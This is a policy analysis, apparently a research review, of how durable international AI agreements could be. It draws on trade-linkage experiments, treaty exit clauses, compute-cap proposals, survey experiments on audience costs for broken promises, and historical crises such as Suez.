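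The economist William Nordhaus had reached more hopeful results in 2015, when he proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put tariffs on everyone else. In some of his scenarios every country joined, so none paid the tariff. But he assumed that all countries had agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise is not credible, because a country that faces tariffs does best by imposing its own. Once they allow retaliation, linkage is at best a coordination game.

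They tested this on students at two German universities, in groups of five. The students chose between red and black cards, and the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. After five rounds without linkage, each group voted on whether to link the two issues for the next five rounds, and repeated the vote three more times. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose linkage on everyone. In others, linkage needed three or four votes, depending on the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute for all five rounds.

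| Value of trade | Votes needed to link | Groups that linked at least once | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ($b=3$) | 1 | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated very well, 4 failed |
| High ($b=3$) | 3, with a binding commitment | 19 of 20 | Almost all coordinated very well |
| Low ($b=1$) | 1 | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half coordinated |
| Low ($b=1$) | 4, with a binding commitment | 15 of 20 | Those that linked coordinated |

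Letting one player impose linkage made groups more likely to try it early, but also more likely to fail. Groups seldom recovered from a failure, and in 15 of 18 cases they kept failing or gave up linkage. When trade was worth little and one vote was enough to impose linkage, players averaged 10.8 points in the first five linked rounds, down from 11.3 in the rounds before.

The groups that needed several votes were slower to link, but many eventually did. When trade was worth a lot, half of them linked at the first vote and 95 percent at the last. Members were free to vote against linkage each time, but this regular chance to leave did not make the agreements collapse.

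Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version that required a majority vote for linkage but did not oblige those who voted for it to contribute. It performed no better than letting one player decide. In the experiment, majority support was not enough, and players needed to know that the supporters would have to act on it. This matters for AI because many governments have relied on non-binding declarations.

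An AI agreement could link cooperation to trade in chips or access to cloud computing and advanced models. A new leader who had promised nothing would still face losing that trade, so linkage does not depend on voters holding successors responsible for inherited commitments. But the trade must be worth more than the gain from free riding. In the experiment, trade with everyone was worth 4 or 12 points and free riding was worth 3. If AI progress raised the gain from free riding to 5, linkage would stop working in the low-trade version even if trade policy stayed the same. The players were also identical, whereas the United States and China would dominate an AI agreement and could probably survive a trade war better than most other members.

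### Why agreements include a way out

Most international agreements include a right to leave. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements, and Helfer reports that 60 percent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) used a later sample and found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of agreements and escape clauses in 19 percent. An escape clause lets a state set aside particular duties for a time while remaining a member. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause, or end date.

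*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, adds that the typical agreement expires after a fixed period. Koremenos points out that this is hard to reconcile with the common view that states make their promises credible by tying their own hands. The chapter's explanation is that states often cannot tell whether cooperation will still suit them in ten years, and may refuse to begin without a way to renegotiate or leave.

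The details of an exit clause determine how much protection the other members get. The most common clauses require six or twelve months' notice, according to Helfer. All the treaty's obligations continue during that time, so a state can't lawfully violate a rule immediately after announcing its withdrawal. It also remains responsible for any breach it commits before it leaves. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had stronger incentives to cheat.

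Some treaties forbid withdrawal for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after they end. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, for instance by keeping inspectors in a country's data centres for several years after it withdraws.

Arms control treaties often require a withdrawing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have forced it to leave. But they generally let that state decide whether the events are serious enough, so the requirement probably embarrasses governments more than it restrains them.

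A model by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, helps to show what notice is worth in an AI race. Two powers have agreed to hold back. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning a race is worth $W$. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which an uncontrolled race would cause with probability $p$. If the first side to break the agreement would win a race that avoided catastrophe with probability $q$, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

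$$W(1-p)\,q < 1.$$

With $W$ at 1.5 and $p$ at 0.1, the agreement is stable unless the first side to break it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If $W$ rises to 2, the threshold drops to about 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie, writing about secret violations, observe that fast detection keeps $q$ close to one half because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. Advance notice should do the same for open exit, since the other side learns of the plan before the race begins.

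This protection has limits. If winning is worth more than about 2.2, an even chance of winning is enough to tempt a country to leave. A country that is already ahead will have better than even odds of winning however much warning it gives.

### A four-month notice period for an AI agreement

The most detailed exit proposal for AI is part of Finke's plan to cap training compute. Finke distinguishes between relaxing the cap, which means raising it in steps as the danger recedes, and terminating the agreement.

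The agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and they would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

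Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. This would let them leave the cap in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and started building a data centre for them. Finke bases the four months on the fastest completed build of a gigawatt-scale data centre, which took about that long, although the fastest planned construction time is 12 months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and that construction won't get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

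The short notice period makes sense for the danger it addresses, but it offers little protection against a new leader at home. A president who took office in January could announce an exit that week and complete it by early summer. A longer period can delay the exit until after an election, as the Paris Agreement's rules did in 2020. One compromise would allow exit at four months' notice only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building, and require several years' notice otherwise.

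The five-year term creates a similar opening. Every five-year period includes at least one American presidential election, so the renewal might fall to a government that never wanted the agreement. That government could decline to renew without having to exit or break a rule. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race, and that lobbyists could time their efforts to the end date.

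### Does hard exit produce shallow promises?

States might refuse to join an agreement that is hard to leave, or might join only after weakening its obligations.

Some evidence suggests that strict exit terms need not deter states from joining an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. A long notice period restricts the state that signs, but it also protects that state from sudden departures by others, which may be worth more when every state is tempted to free ride. However, few agreements had such long periods, and their other features might account for part of the difference.

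Evidence from alliances gives more support to the worry about weak obligations. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) argues that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking promises, so they promise carefully. In data on alliances from 1815 to 2003, pacts among democracies were more likely to require only consultation. When democracies did promise to defend each other, they were more likely to limit the circumstances in which the promise applied. For example, the United States limited its military obligations under the Southeast Asian defence treaty of the 1950s to cases of "communist aggression", so that it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India.

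This seems to conflict with Mattes's finding that some democratic governments deliberately choose the stronger pact. Both can be true if the choice depends on who will face the consequences of a breach. A leader who expects to stay in office will be careful about a promise that might later hurt them, while one who expects to lose the next election can leave the consequences to an opponent.

Chiba and colleagues also conclude that if governments that fear a penalty promise only what they already expect to do, a good record of compliance may result more from cautious drafting than from the penalty. This complicates any study of durability, because an AI agreement that nobody breaks might ask for very little.

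It is also unclear whether an easy exit destroys cooperation among those who join. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu gave players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the option to leave. Making that option more valuable left the rate of cooperation broadly unchanged, though it affected whether players punished cheating by cheating back or by leaving. The game involved partnerships rather than large groups, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of unravelling in the ten-country example.

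### When lock-in preserves a bad rule

Groups that defend a good rule will keep defending it after it has become useless. This is a particular danger for caps on training compute, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, an unchanged cap would permit models that would have needed 32 times as much compute when the members signed. Auditors would still have work and labs would still have expensive compliance departments, but the cap would no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent. A cap can also become too strict and block useful systems that researchers have learned to make safe.

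The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set initial thresholds for oversight that range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and two researchers cited in the review think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. No legislature could ratify a new treaty that often, so the members would have to delegate the decision.

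States can also keep a bad exit rule out of habit. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign agreements whose withdrawal clauses resembled those in agreements they had already signed. They suggest that government experts prefer familiar wording even when a better design exists, partly because it vindicates their earlier advice. If that is right, negotiators may copy the exit terms of the first serious AI agreement into later ones, whether or not those terms worked well.

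A sensible design would make it slow to leave an agreement and quick to revise its technical limits. Aarne and Petrie explore how AI chips might help if each contained a secure processor that enforced agreed rules. The rules would expire after a set time, perhaps a month at first, and the chip would lock itself unless its owner installed an update signed by all the major powers. Members would have to keep up with the current rules, and a country that stayed outside the process could lose the use of its chips.

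Giving every major power a veto over updates protects each from abuse, but it also lets the power least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. A hostile new leader could also sabotage the agreement without leaving it, by refusing to sign any update until everyone's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules when the powers cannot agree on new ones. The chips would keep running, but the rules would become more outdated with each extension.

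They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules could only become more permissive. Countries might accept strict limits more readily if they knew that nobody could tighten them later. But the members could not respond within the agreement to a newly discovered danger, so they would have to make the first rules strict enough to cover risks they did not yet understand.

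## Survey experiments on broken promises

The theory assumes that audiences punish leaders who break their word, but this is hard to test with historical cases. A leader who expects a heavy penalty for breaking a promise will usually keep it or avoid making it, so the largest penalties seldom occur. Political scientists have tried to address this problem with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a short fictional story, called a vignette. If one group reads that the president kept a promise and another reads that the president broke it, the difference in approval between the groups is an estimate of the penalty.

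### Threats that a president does not carry out

Most of these experiments follow one that Michael Tomz published in 2007. Americans read that a country had invaded its neighbour. In the "stay out" version, the president said the United States would not get involved, and it didn't. In the "back down" version, the president threatened to send troops if the invasion continued, but sent none when it did. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that backing down lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. Asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents pointed to the president's inconsistency.

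The two versions differ in more than the broken promise, though. Someone who dislikes military threats might disapprove of a president for making one, whatever happened afterwards. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a belligerence cost and separate it from the cost of being inconsistent. Suppose (with invented figures) that 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 50 percent of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and 40 percent of one who makes a threat and backs down. Tomz's comparison would show a penalty of 20 points, but half of it would be for making the threat in the first place. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about consistency, and that the mix of motives varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

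A good excuse also shrinks the penalty. According to Chaudoin (2012), *Promises or Policies?*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that backing down lowered a president's approval by about 22 points. But when the president cited new information that made intervention look unwise, 39 percent approved, compared with 33 percent for a president who had stayed out from the start. That 6-point difference could be chance, but the excuse seems to have removed the penalty.

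### Promises to stay out of a war

An AI safety commitment is an assurance, so an experiment in which the president promises not to act is a closer match. Levy and colleagues ran one in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept Tomz's invasion story but added a president who promises to stay out and then sends troops.

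| The president said the US would | The president then | Approve, no reason given | Approve, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The fair comparison is between presidents who took the same final action. For those who stayed out, breaking a threat lowered approval by 22 points. For those who sent troops, breaking an assurance lowered it by 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 19. The table shows little sign of a belligerence cost in the sample as a whole, since a president who threatened and then fought was about as popular as one who stayed out. But the average could hide opposing reactions from people who like threats and people who hate them, and those two groups may support different parties.

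Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller penalty. When the president gave no reason, readers were 8 points more likely to assume that new information had prompted a decision to go in than a decision to back out. They may also have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time", so that a later intervention hardly broke it. If the second explanation is right, the penalty for breaking an AI assurance would be larger when the government had specified exactly what it would not do and until when. Levy and colleagues left testing this to a future experiment.

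The last column of the table is the most worrying for an AI agreement. A president who broke the assurance and cited new information was only 2 points less popular than one who threatened war and went through with it, a gap well within the margin of error. The information in the story was strong because military experts agreed with it, but a follow-up survey found that either new intelligence or expert support alone could reduce the penalty. A government that wanted to exceed a cap on training could say that its spies had found a secret project abroad, and voters would have no way to check. Requiring inspectors to confirm the project first would make the excuse harder to invent.

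The 12-point penalty may not exist. Makito Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. Kai Quek had found one in a similar experiment in 2017, so the effect may depend on when researchers ask and what else is in the news. AI agreements need a penalty for breaking promises, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for a penalty for backing down from threats.

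Researchers also disagree about what voters are punishing. In Levy and colleagues' data, voters worried mainly that other countries would no longer believe American promises, while doubts about the president's competence played a smaller and less consistent role. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports the opposite from research with Nicholas Sambanis: voters cared more about whether the leader seemed competent than about the country's reputation, and earlier work had overestimated audience costs. The disagreement matters for inherited commitments because a new president who breaks a predecessor's promise damages the country's reputation as much as the predecessor would have, but might still look competent and could even win credit for getting out of a bad deal.

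### What foreign audiences believe

The audience for a broken promise can include people abroad as well as a country's own voters. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a story set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, either China's promise of a peaceful rise or Japan's policy of military restraint. All of them then said how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

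Learning about China's earlier promise lowered its credibility by 0.40 on a four-point scale and reduced the share of people likely to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by only 0.16, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Americans seem to judge a rival more harshly than an ally for the same behavior.

Neither country's breach significantly changed Americans' willingness to work with its government, and the heavier penalty for the rival did not appear in answers to the questions about support, trust or cooperation. A government can therefore lose credibility without losing much else. In the inequality $V + P \ge G$, a breach adds to $P$ only if it makes other countries withhold something the government wants. People who say they no longer believe China but would still work with it are not obviously withholding anything.

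A second doubt arises if people in other countries also judge allies more leniently than rivals. The United States probably cares most about its reputation among its allies. If their citizens excuse an American breach as readily as these Americans excused a Japanese one, the audience with the most influence over Washington will also be the most lenient.

An audience cost can reassure a rival only if the rival notices it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, an October 2025 experiment with 1,404 Americans, this time as citizens of the threatened country. In the scenario, Country A wanted the United States to close a military base in neighbouring Country B. Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing in some versions, and made no threat in others. Participants guessed how Country A's people would judge their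 leader.

They expected an empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 28.6 points. Country A's type of government made no clear difference. The expected drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship. A threat also had a similar effect on the share of people who thought an attack likely, raising it by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

For an agreement with China, this result offers only limited support for the idea that Americans might see a public promise by Xi Jinping as politically damaging for him to break. Participants judged whether people in Country A would disapprove, and a dictator can survive a great deal of disapproval. The experiment also used a threat, and the evidence above suggests that broken assurances draw a weaker reaction. Finally, the participants were members of the public, and leaders may reason differently. The historical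 record suggests that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the Cuban missile crisis, gave little thought to President Kennedy's audience costs.

### When voters already have an opinion

People may object to a broken agreement because their leader broke a promise (a consistency effect) or because they dislike the new policy (a policy effect). Only the consistency effect is an audience cost.

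Chaudoin tried to measure the two in 2012 with about 3,500 Americans. They read about a fictional maker of metal brackets that was losing business to a cheaper European rival. In the story, the president restricted imports to save the company's jobs. Some participants read that the restrictions would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Others read an economic objection, an objection with no real content, or none at all.

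Mentioning the agreements reduced the president's approval from 68.8 to 58.0 percent. The economic objection, that the restrictions would cost jobs at construction firms, reduced it by only about 1 point. But Chaudoin had also asked what people thought of free trade in general:

| View of free trade | Approve, no objection given | Approve, told that it breaks agreements | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
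| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

Chaudoin concludes that only people with no opinion on trade reacted to the broken agreement. Opponents of free trade liked the restrictions too much to mind the breach. Supporters, on this account, already had a reason to object to the restrictions, so the broken agreement made little difference to them.

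That conclusion is too strong. The changes of 14.0 and 5.2 points differ by 8.8, but the p-values Chaudoin reports imply a standard error of about 9 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Even the 14-point drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The objection with no content also lowered approval by 7.6 points among people with no opinion. Some of them may have been responding only to being told that there was a case against the policy.

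Two other results support Chaudoin's broader point that opinions about the policy matter more than the broken promise. People's views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the arguments they read. In a follow-up, some participants first answered questions about unemployment and about foreign competition taking American jobs. Breaking the agreement lowered the president's approval by about 10 points among participants who skipped these questions, but by only 2.4 points among those who answered them. A few minutes of thinking about jobs removed most of the penalty, and a government that wanted to drop an AI agreement could spend months talking about jobs or China to similar effect.

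In a smaller follow-up with about 500 people, Chaudoin varied the reason for respecting the agreement. Some read that the United States would be going back on its word, some that Europe would retaliate against American products, and some that the World Trade Organization would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. The effects of retaliation and illegality were statistically significant, while the effect of going back on one's word narrowly missed significance. The sample is too small to rank the three. The result fits the idea of linking an AI agreement to trade, because retaliation would give voters a reason to object even if they did not care about the promise. But as Chaudoin points out, countries can threaten retaliation without an agreement, so this part of the penalty doesn't depend on a promise.

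### How a pledge changes what voters want

In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked whether a promise makes people more willing to pay for keeping it. In late 2018, after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, 2,230 Americans read about a future in which the country either rejoined and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent, or stayed out and pledged nothing. They then chose between pairs of policies.

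Without a pledge, 64 percent preferred a 25 percent cut, at $32 a month for the average household, to doing nothing. With a pledge, 78 percent did. The pledge moved Republicans more than anyone, from 46 to 66 percent. It made an even larger difference when the alternative was a 10 percent cut for $10 a month. Tingley and Tomz repeated this choice with other prices for the larger cut, using a second sample of 1,574 people:

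| Monthly cost of the 25 percent cut | Prefer it to a 10 percent cut, no pledge | Prefer it, with a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 53% | 77% |
| $32 | 36% | 65% |
| $64 | 27% | 63% |
| $128 | 19% | 45% |

This illustrates the power shift problem about as clearly as a survey can. The pledge added between 24 and 36 points at every price. At $32 and $64, it turned minority support into majority support. At $128, it still added 26 points, but the higher price led most people to prefer the cheaper policy.

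The level of the pledge mattered too. A third experiment, with 1,248 people, tested US pledges to cut emissions by either 10 or 30 percent. With a 10 percent pledge, only 28 percent of respondents preferred a 25 percent cut to a 10 percent cut, fewer than with no pledge, because the pledge had made the weaker policy more acceptable. A 30 percent pledge was less effective than a 25 percent pledge because neither policy on offer would have met it.

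An AI agreement with a cap that allows almost everything might make voters more comfortable with reckless development. A cap that no government can meet would give voters little reason to prefer a small breach to a large one. Similarly, people who had read about the 25 percent pledge had to choose between a 10 percent cut and doing nothing, both of which would have broken it. The pledge had no effect on their choice, which suggests that a promise may stop restraining a government once it is sure to miss its target.

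These effects are much larger than Chaudoin's, and the design probably explains part of the gap. At each choice, Tingley and Tomz reminded people which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it, a reminder people do not get from the news. People may also take a pledge as a sign that the policy is sensible, since their government has chosen to adopt it, and that effect could fade when a new government says the opposite.

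### A pledge that the president inherited

Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, come closest to testing an inherited commitment. In April 2022 they told 1,232 Americans that the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut its emissions by 65 percent within ten years. "President Smith", elected after the pledge, had then introduced policies that would either meet the target or prevent the country from meeting it. Participants also read whether other big emitters, such as China and Europe, were keeping their own promises. These were the president's average approval ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

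| | Others keep their pledges | Others break their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| President Smith keeps the pledge | 0.741 | 0.724 |
| President Smith breaks the pledge | 0.251 | 0.305 |

Breaking the pledge lowered approval of President Smith by about 0.45 on average, a very large effect for a survey experiment. Respondents disapproved even though Smith had not made the pledge.

Much of that disapproval may be a reaction to the policy rather than to the broken promise. A president who prevents the country from meeting a climate target also has a weak climate policy, which many people would dislike even if nobody had promised anything. To address this problem, Casler and colleagues ran another experiment in April 2024 with about 2,000 people. This time, all participants read that President Smith supported renewable energy and electric vehicles. Half also read that, according to independent monitors,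 these policies made the country much more likely to meet its target. That information raised approval by 0.037, about a twelfth of the earlier effect.

The true consistency effect could be larger than 0.037, because nobody in the second experiment broke a pledge and people may punish a breach more than they reward success. It could also be smaller, because the monitors' statement told readers that the policies worked, which would please anyone who worries about the climate even without a pledge. Neither experiment included a president who had made the promise personally, so we can't tell whether Smith's penalty was smaller because the promise was inherited. The 30 percent in the earlier table of leaders is still an invented number.

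The results for other countries' behaviour help show whether a commitment can survive a partner's breach. When other countries broke their pledges, people were slightly more forgiving of a president who did the same, by 0.05. Approval of a president who kept the pledge was almost the same whether or not other countries had kept theirs, so voters did not seem to feel foolish for keeping a promise that others had broken. They might feel differently about an AI cap, because a country that limits its AI alone could fall behind a military rival, whereas keeping climate promises alone wastes some money.

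The penalty President Smith faced for breaking the pledge varied widely by party, from 0.56 among Democrats to 0.33 among independents and 0.13 among Republicans. The sample had only 188 Republicans and more than three times as many Democrats, so the average penalty of 0.45 overstates what a president would face nationally.

### Leaving an organisation openly

In the experiments so far, the president breaks a commitment without formally leaving it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied formal withdrawal in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*. Shortly before the 2020 election, they asked Americans what the United States should do about international organisations that sometimes fall short. Nine percent said it should definitely withdraw, 26 percent said probably withdraw, 40 percent said probably remain and 25 percent said definitely remain.

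So 65 percent preferred to stay in an imperfect organisation, but that majority would protect an AI agreement only if leaders needed its votes. In the experiments that followed, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas showed people pairs of fictional presidential candidates with different views on withdrawal. Candidates who wanted to leave gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. A Republican president may therefore gain support by leaving an organisation, contrary to what audience cost theory predicts.

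They also found that people became more willing to leave when they read that withdrawal would serve the national interest. The effect came mainly from independents. American leaders often make this argument. Over the past hundred years, more than 90 percent of their official justifications for leaving an organisation, or threatening to, have appealed to the cost of membership, to security and sovereignty, or to the harms of globalisation. Appealing to the national interest also works for broken threats. In a 2019 experiment that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, Evers and colleagues found that a president who backed down "in America's interest" lost no approval among Democrats or Republicans.

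### What officials think about promises they may break

The officials who negotiate and sign agreements may think about promises differently from the public. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, surveyed 95 members of the American policy elite. They included former members of Congress, senior officials from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office, and people from business and interest groups. They had an average of 22 years of experience.

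The participants considered whether the United States should join a trade agreement. The experiment independently varied whether the country was certain to comply or had a 50 percent chance of defaulting later, and whether the agreement had a formal way to punish members that broke it. The high risk of default made participants significantly less willing to join, and formal punishment made no difference to this reluctance.

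The reluctance was strongest among those who gave more weight to the future. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think patient officials worry more about the long-term effects of a broken promise, either lost reputation or informal retaliation, though the experiment could not distinguish between the two. With only 95 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect of formal punishment.

This is better evidence for audience costs than most of the public surveys provide, because it concerns people who influence such decisions and who seem to expect consequences for breaking their word. However, Hafner-Burton and colleagues list unexpected changes in technology and political attitudes among the things that stop countries from keeping their promises, and an AI agreement would be exposed to both. Conscientious officials might therefore refuse to sign one, leaving agreements to those who care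 less about the consequences. The experiment also asked only about joining agreements, and officials who inherited one they never wanted might feel much less reluctant to break it.

### From disapproval to lost votes

A president can withstand some disapproval, especially early in a term or from people who would never have voted for them. Casler and colleagues measured effects on votes directly in late 2022 by asking 2,013 Americans to choose between pairs of fictional presidential candidates who differed in twelve ways, including party, age and tax policy. Candidates who said they would miss the country's climate target to keep energy cheap lost 6 points of their expected vote. Those who promised tax cuts only for people with high incomes lost 16 points. After Casler and colleagues adjusted for careless answers, the loss from missing the climate target rose to about 13 points.

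Nearly all of the penalty for rejecting the target came from Democrats. Rejecting it lowered a candidate's support among Democrats by 13 points, while Republicans chose the candidate who rejected it 51 percent of the time. Party loyalty also offset much of the penalty. In general election contests, Democrats still voted for their own party's candidate 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the target, compared with 67 percent overall. The loss was 14 points in Democratic primaries, where voters could punish a candidate without helping the other party.

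Republicans had mildly disapproved of President Smith for breaking the pledge, but this did not affect their votes once they had other things to weigh against it. This suggests that an audience cost depends on who is in the leader's coalition. If the people who care about an AI agreement all vote for one party, only that party's leaders have much reason to fear losing votes by abandoning it.

Everyone who reads a vignette also learns of the promise, whereas real voters often haven't heard of it. In one poll that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention, only 58 percent of Americans knew that a new trade agreement with Canada and Mexico had replaced NAFTA. Casler and colleagues argue that specific targets help because journalists can report whether a country is on track. They searched about 95,000 short clips of television news about climate change for words such as "target", "pledge" and "fail".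 Clips that mentioned Paris were 10 percentage points more likely to contain one. This is suggestive at best, because anyone talking about the Paris Agreement is likely to use the word "pledge" whether or not the agreement has made the debate clearer. Still, it seems easier to tell voters that a government has exceeded a limit on computing power than that it has failed to develop AI responsibly.

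In most of these stories, no politician argues about what the breach means. In reality, a president who breaks an AI agreement will say that the other side cheated first or that the agreement was about to become useless, and friendly politicians and broadcasters will repeat it. Opponents will say that the president has endangered the country and made its promises worthless. The experiments on new information and the national interest show that the president's arguments can be very effective. They provide less evidence of how voters react when they hear both sides, as they normally do in a democracy. They also do not show how long the anger lasts, because participants usually answer a few minutes after learning of the breach.

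### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how voters react to a broken AI safety promise. Opinion polls on AI treaties are a weaker substitute because they can show that most people want a treaty, but not how much they would mind the broken promise itself. Pollsters also rarely ask people to choose between a treaty and other issues they vote on, or tell them what a rival country might gain if their own country keeps the treaty.

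A simple experiment could measure both the audience cost of breaking a promise and how much of that cost a successor inherits. In every version, the government would train an AI model above some dangerous threshold. One group would read that the president had promised not to, another that the president's predecessor had promised not to, and a third that nobody had promised anything. The gap between the first and third groups would be the audience cost, and the gap between the second and third would be the part a successor inherits.

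Suppose the penalty for the president who made the promise is 12 points, as Levy and colleagues found for promises to stay out of a war, and the penalty for a successor is 30 percent of that, or 3.6 points. Researchers would need roughly 560 people in each of three groups, or about 1,700 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two presidents. Several of the experiments above had more participants than that. With more people, researchers could also vary how far ahead a rival was and find the point at which voters stop minding that their government broke its word.

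## Evidence from historical crises

In a real crisis, a leader chooses whether to make a threat, how to word it and whether to carry it out. Survey experiments remove those choices, so historical cases are a useful check on the experiments, though the same choices make the cases hard to interpret.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state for leaders who were punished at home for not following through, and found hardly any. From a standard catalogue of crises, they picked those that should be easiest to explain with audience cost theory. Some had a clear ultimatum backed by a show of force. In others, the leader privately worried about punishment, or the public was already pressing for a firm stand.

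Snyder and Borghard found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for backing down. Such a case would be the most convincing evidence of audience costs. If the public had wanted to fight all along, its anger at a retreat would be much weaker evidence, because it might have been just as angry with a leader who had made no threat.

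### Britain and France at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company ran. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would invade Egypt and give them a pretext to take the canal back. Israel attacked on October 29. The next day Britain and France gave both armies twelve hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. If either side refused, they threatened to intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

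Nasser refused. The British and French bombed his airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France declared a cease-fire on November 6 and began to withdraw.

Few ultimatums are plainer than this one, and few retreats are more public. These are the British polls that Snyder and Borghard collected:

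| 1956 | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum and threaten to send troops? | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Was Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

A few days after the Suez cease-fire, 53 percent of Britons polled agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the Middle East. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force and hardly mentioned that he had stopped. Those who objected to the retreat were Conservatives who had wanted a hard line from the beginning, and 15 of them abstained in a confidence vote that the government easily won. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, perhaps with mild pressure from some of these critics. His party increased its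 majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

One weakness of the case is that Eden did attack Egypt, so voters could hardly accuse him of bluffing. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should make a retreat more embarrassing, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. A more important limit is that most of the British public had never wanted the ultimatum. Suez suggests that voters will forgive a leader for dropping a commitment they disliked, but it doesn't show how they would react if he dropped one they supported.

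### Why the cost hardly appeared

Part of the explanation is that leaders seldom commit themselves clearly. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's older study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that bound a government to do something it was not already committed to doing. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out in private that the government had promised to act without saying how, so a naval blockade would be enough to keep the promise.

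Audiences also seem to judge the policy more than the leader's consistency. After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, most Americans at first opposed military action. By mid-March 1980, 60 percent wanted President Carter to do something stronger. Carter threatened military action in April and a week later sent a rescue mission, which failed. He never carried out a military strike. Voters punished him, but Snyder and Borghard found that they complained about weakness and incompetence, and found no direct complaints about a gap between his threats to Iran and his actions. However, no pollster had asked about that gap, which weakens this evidence.

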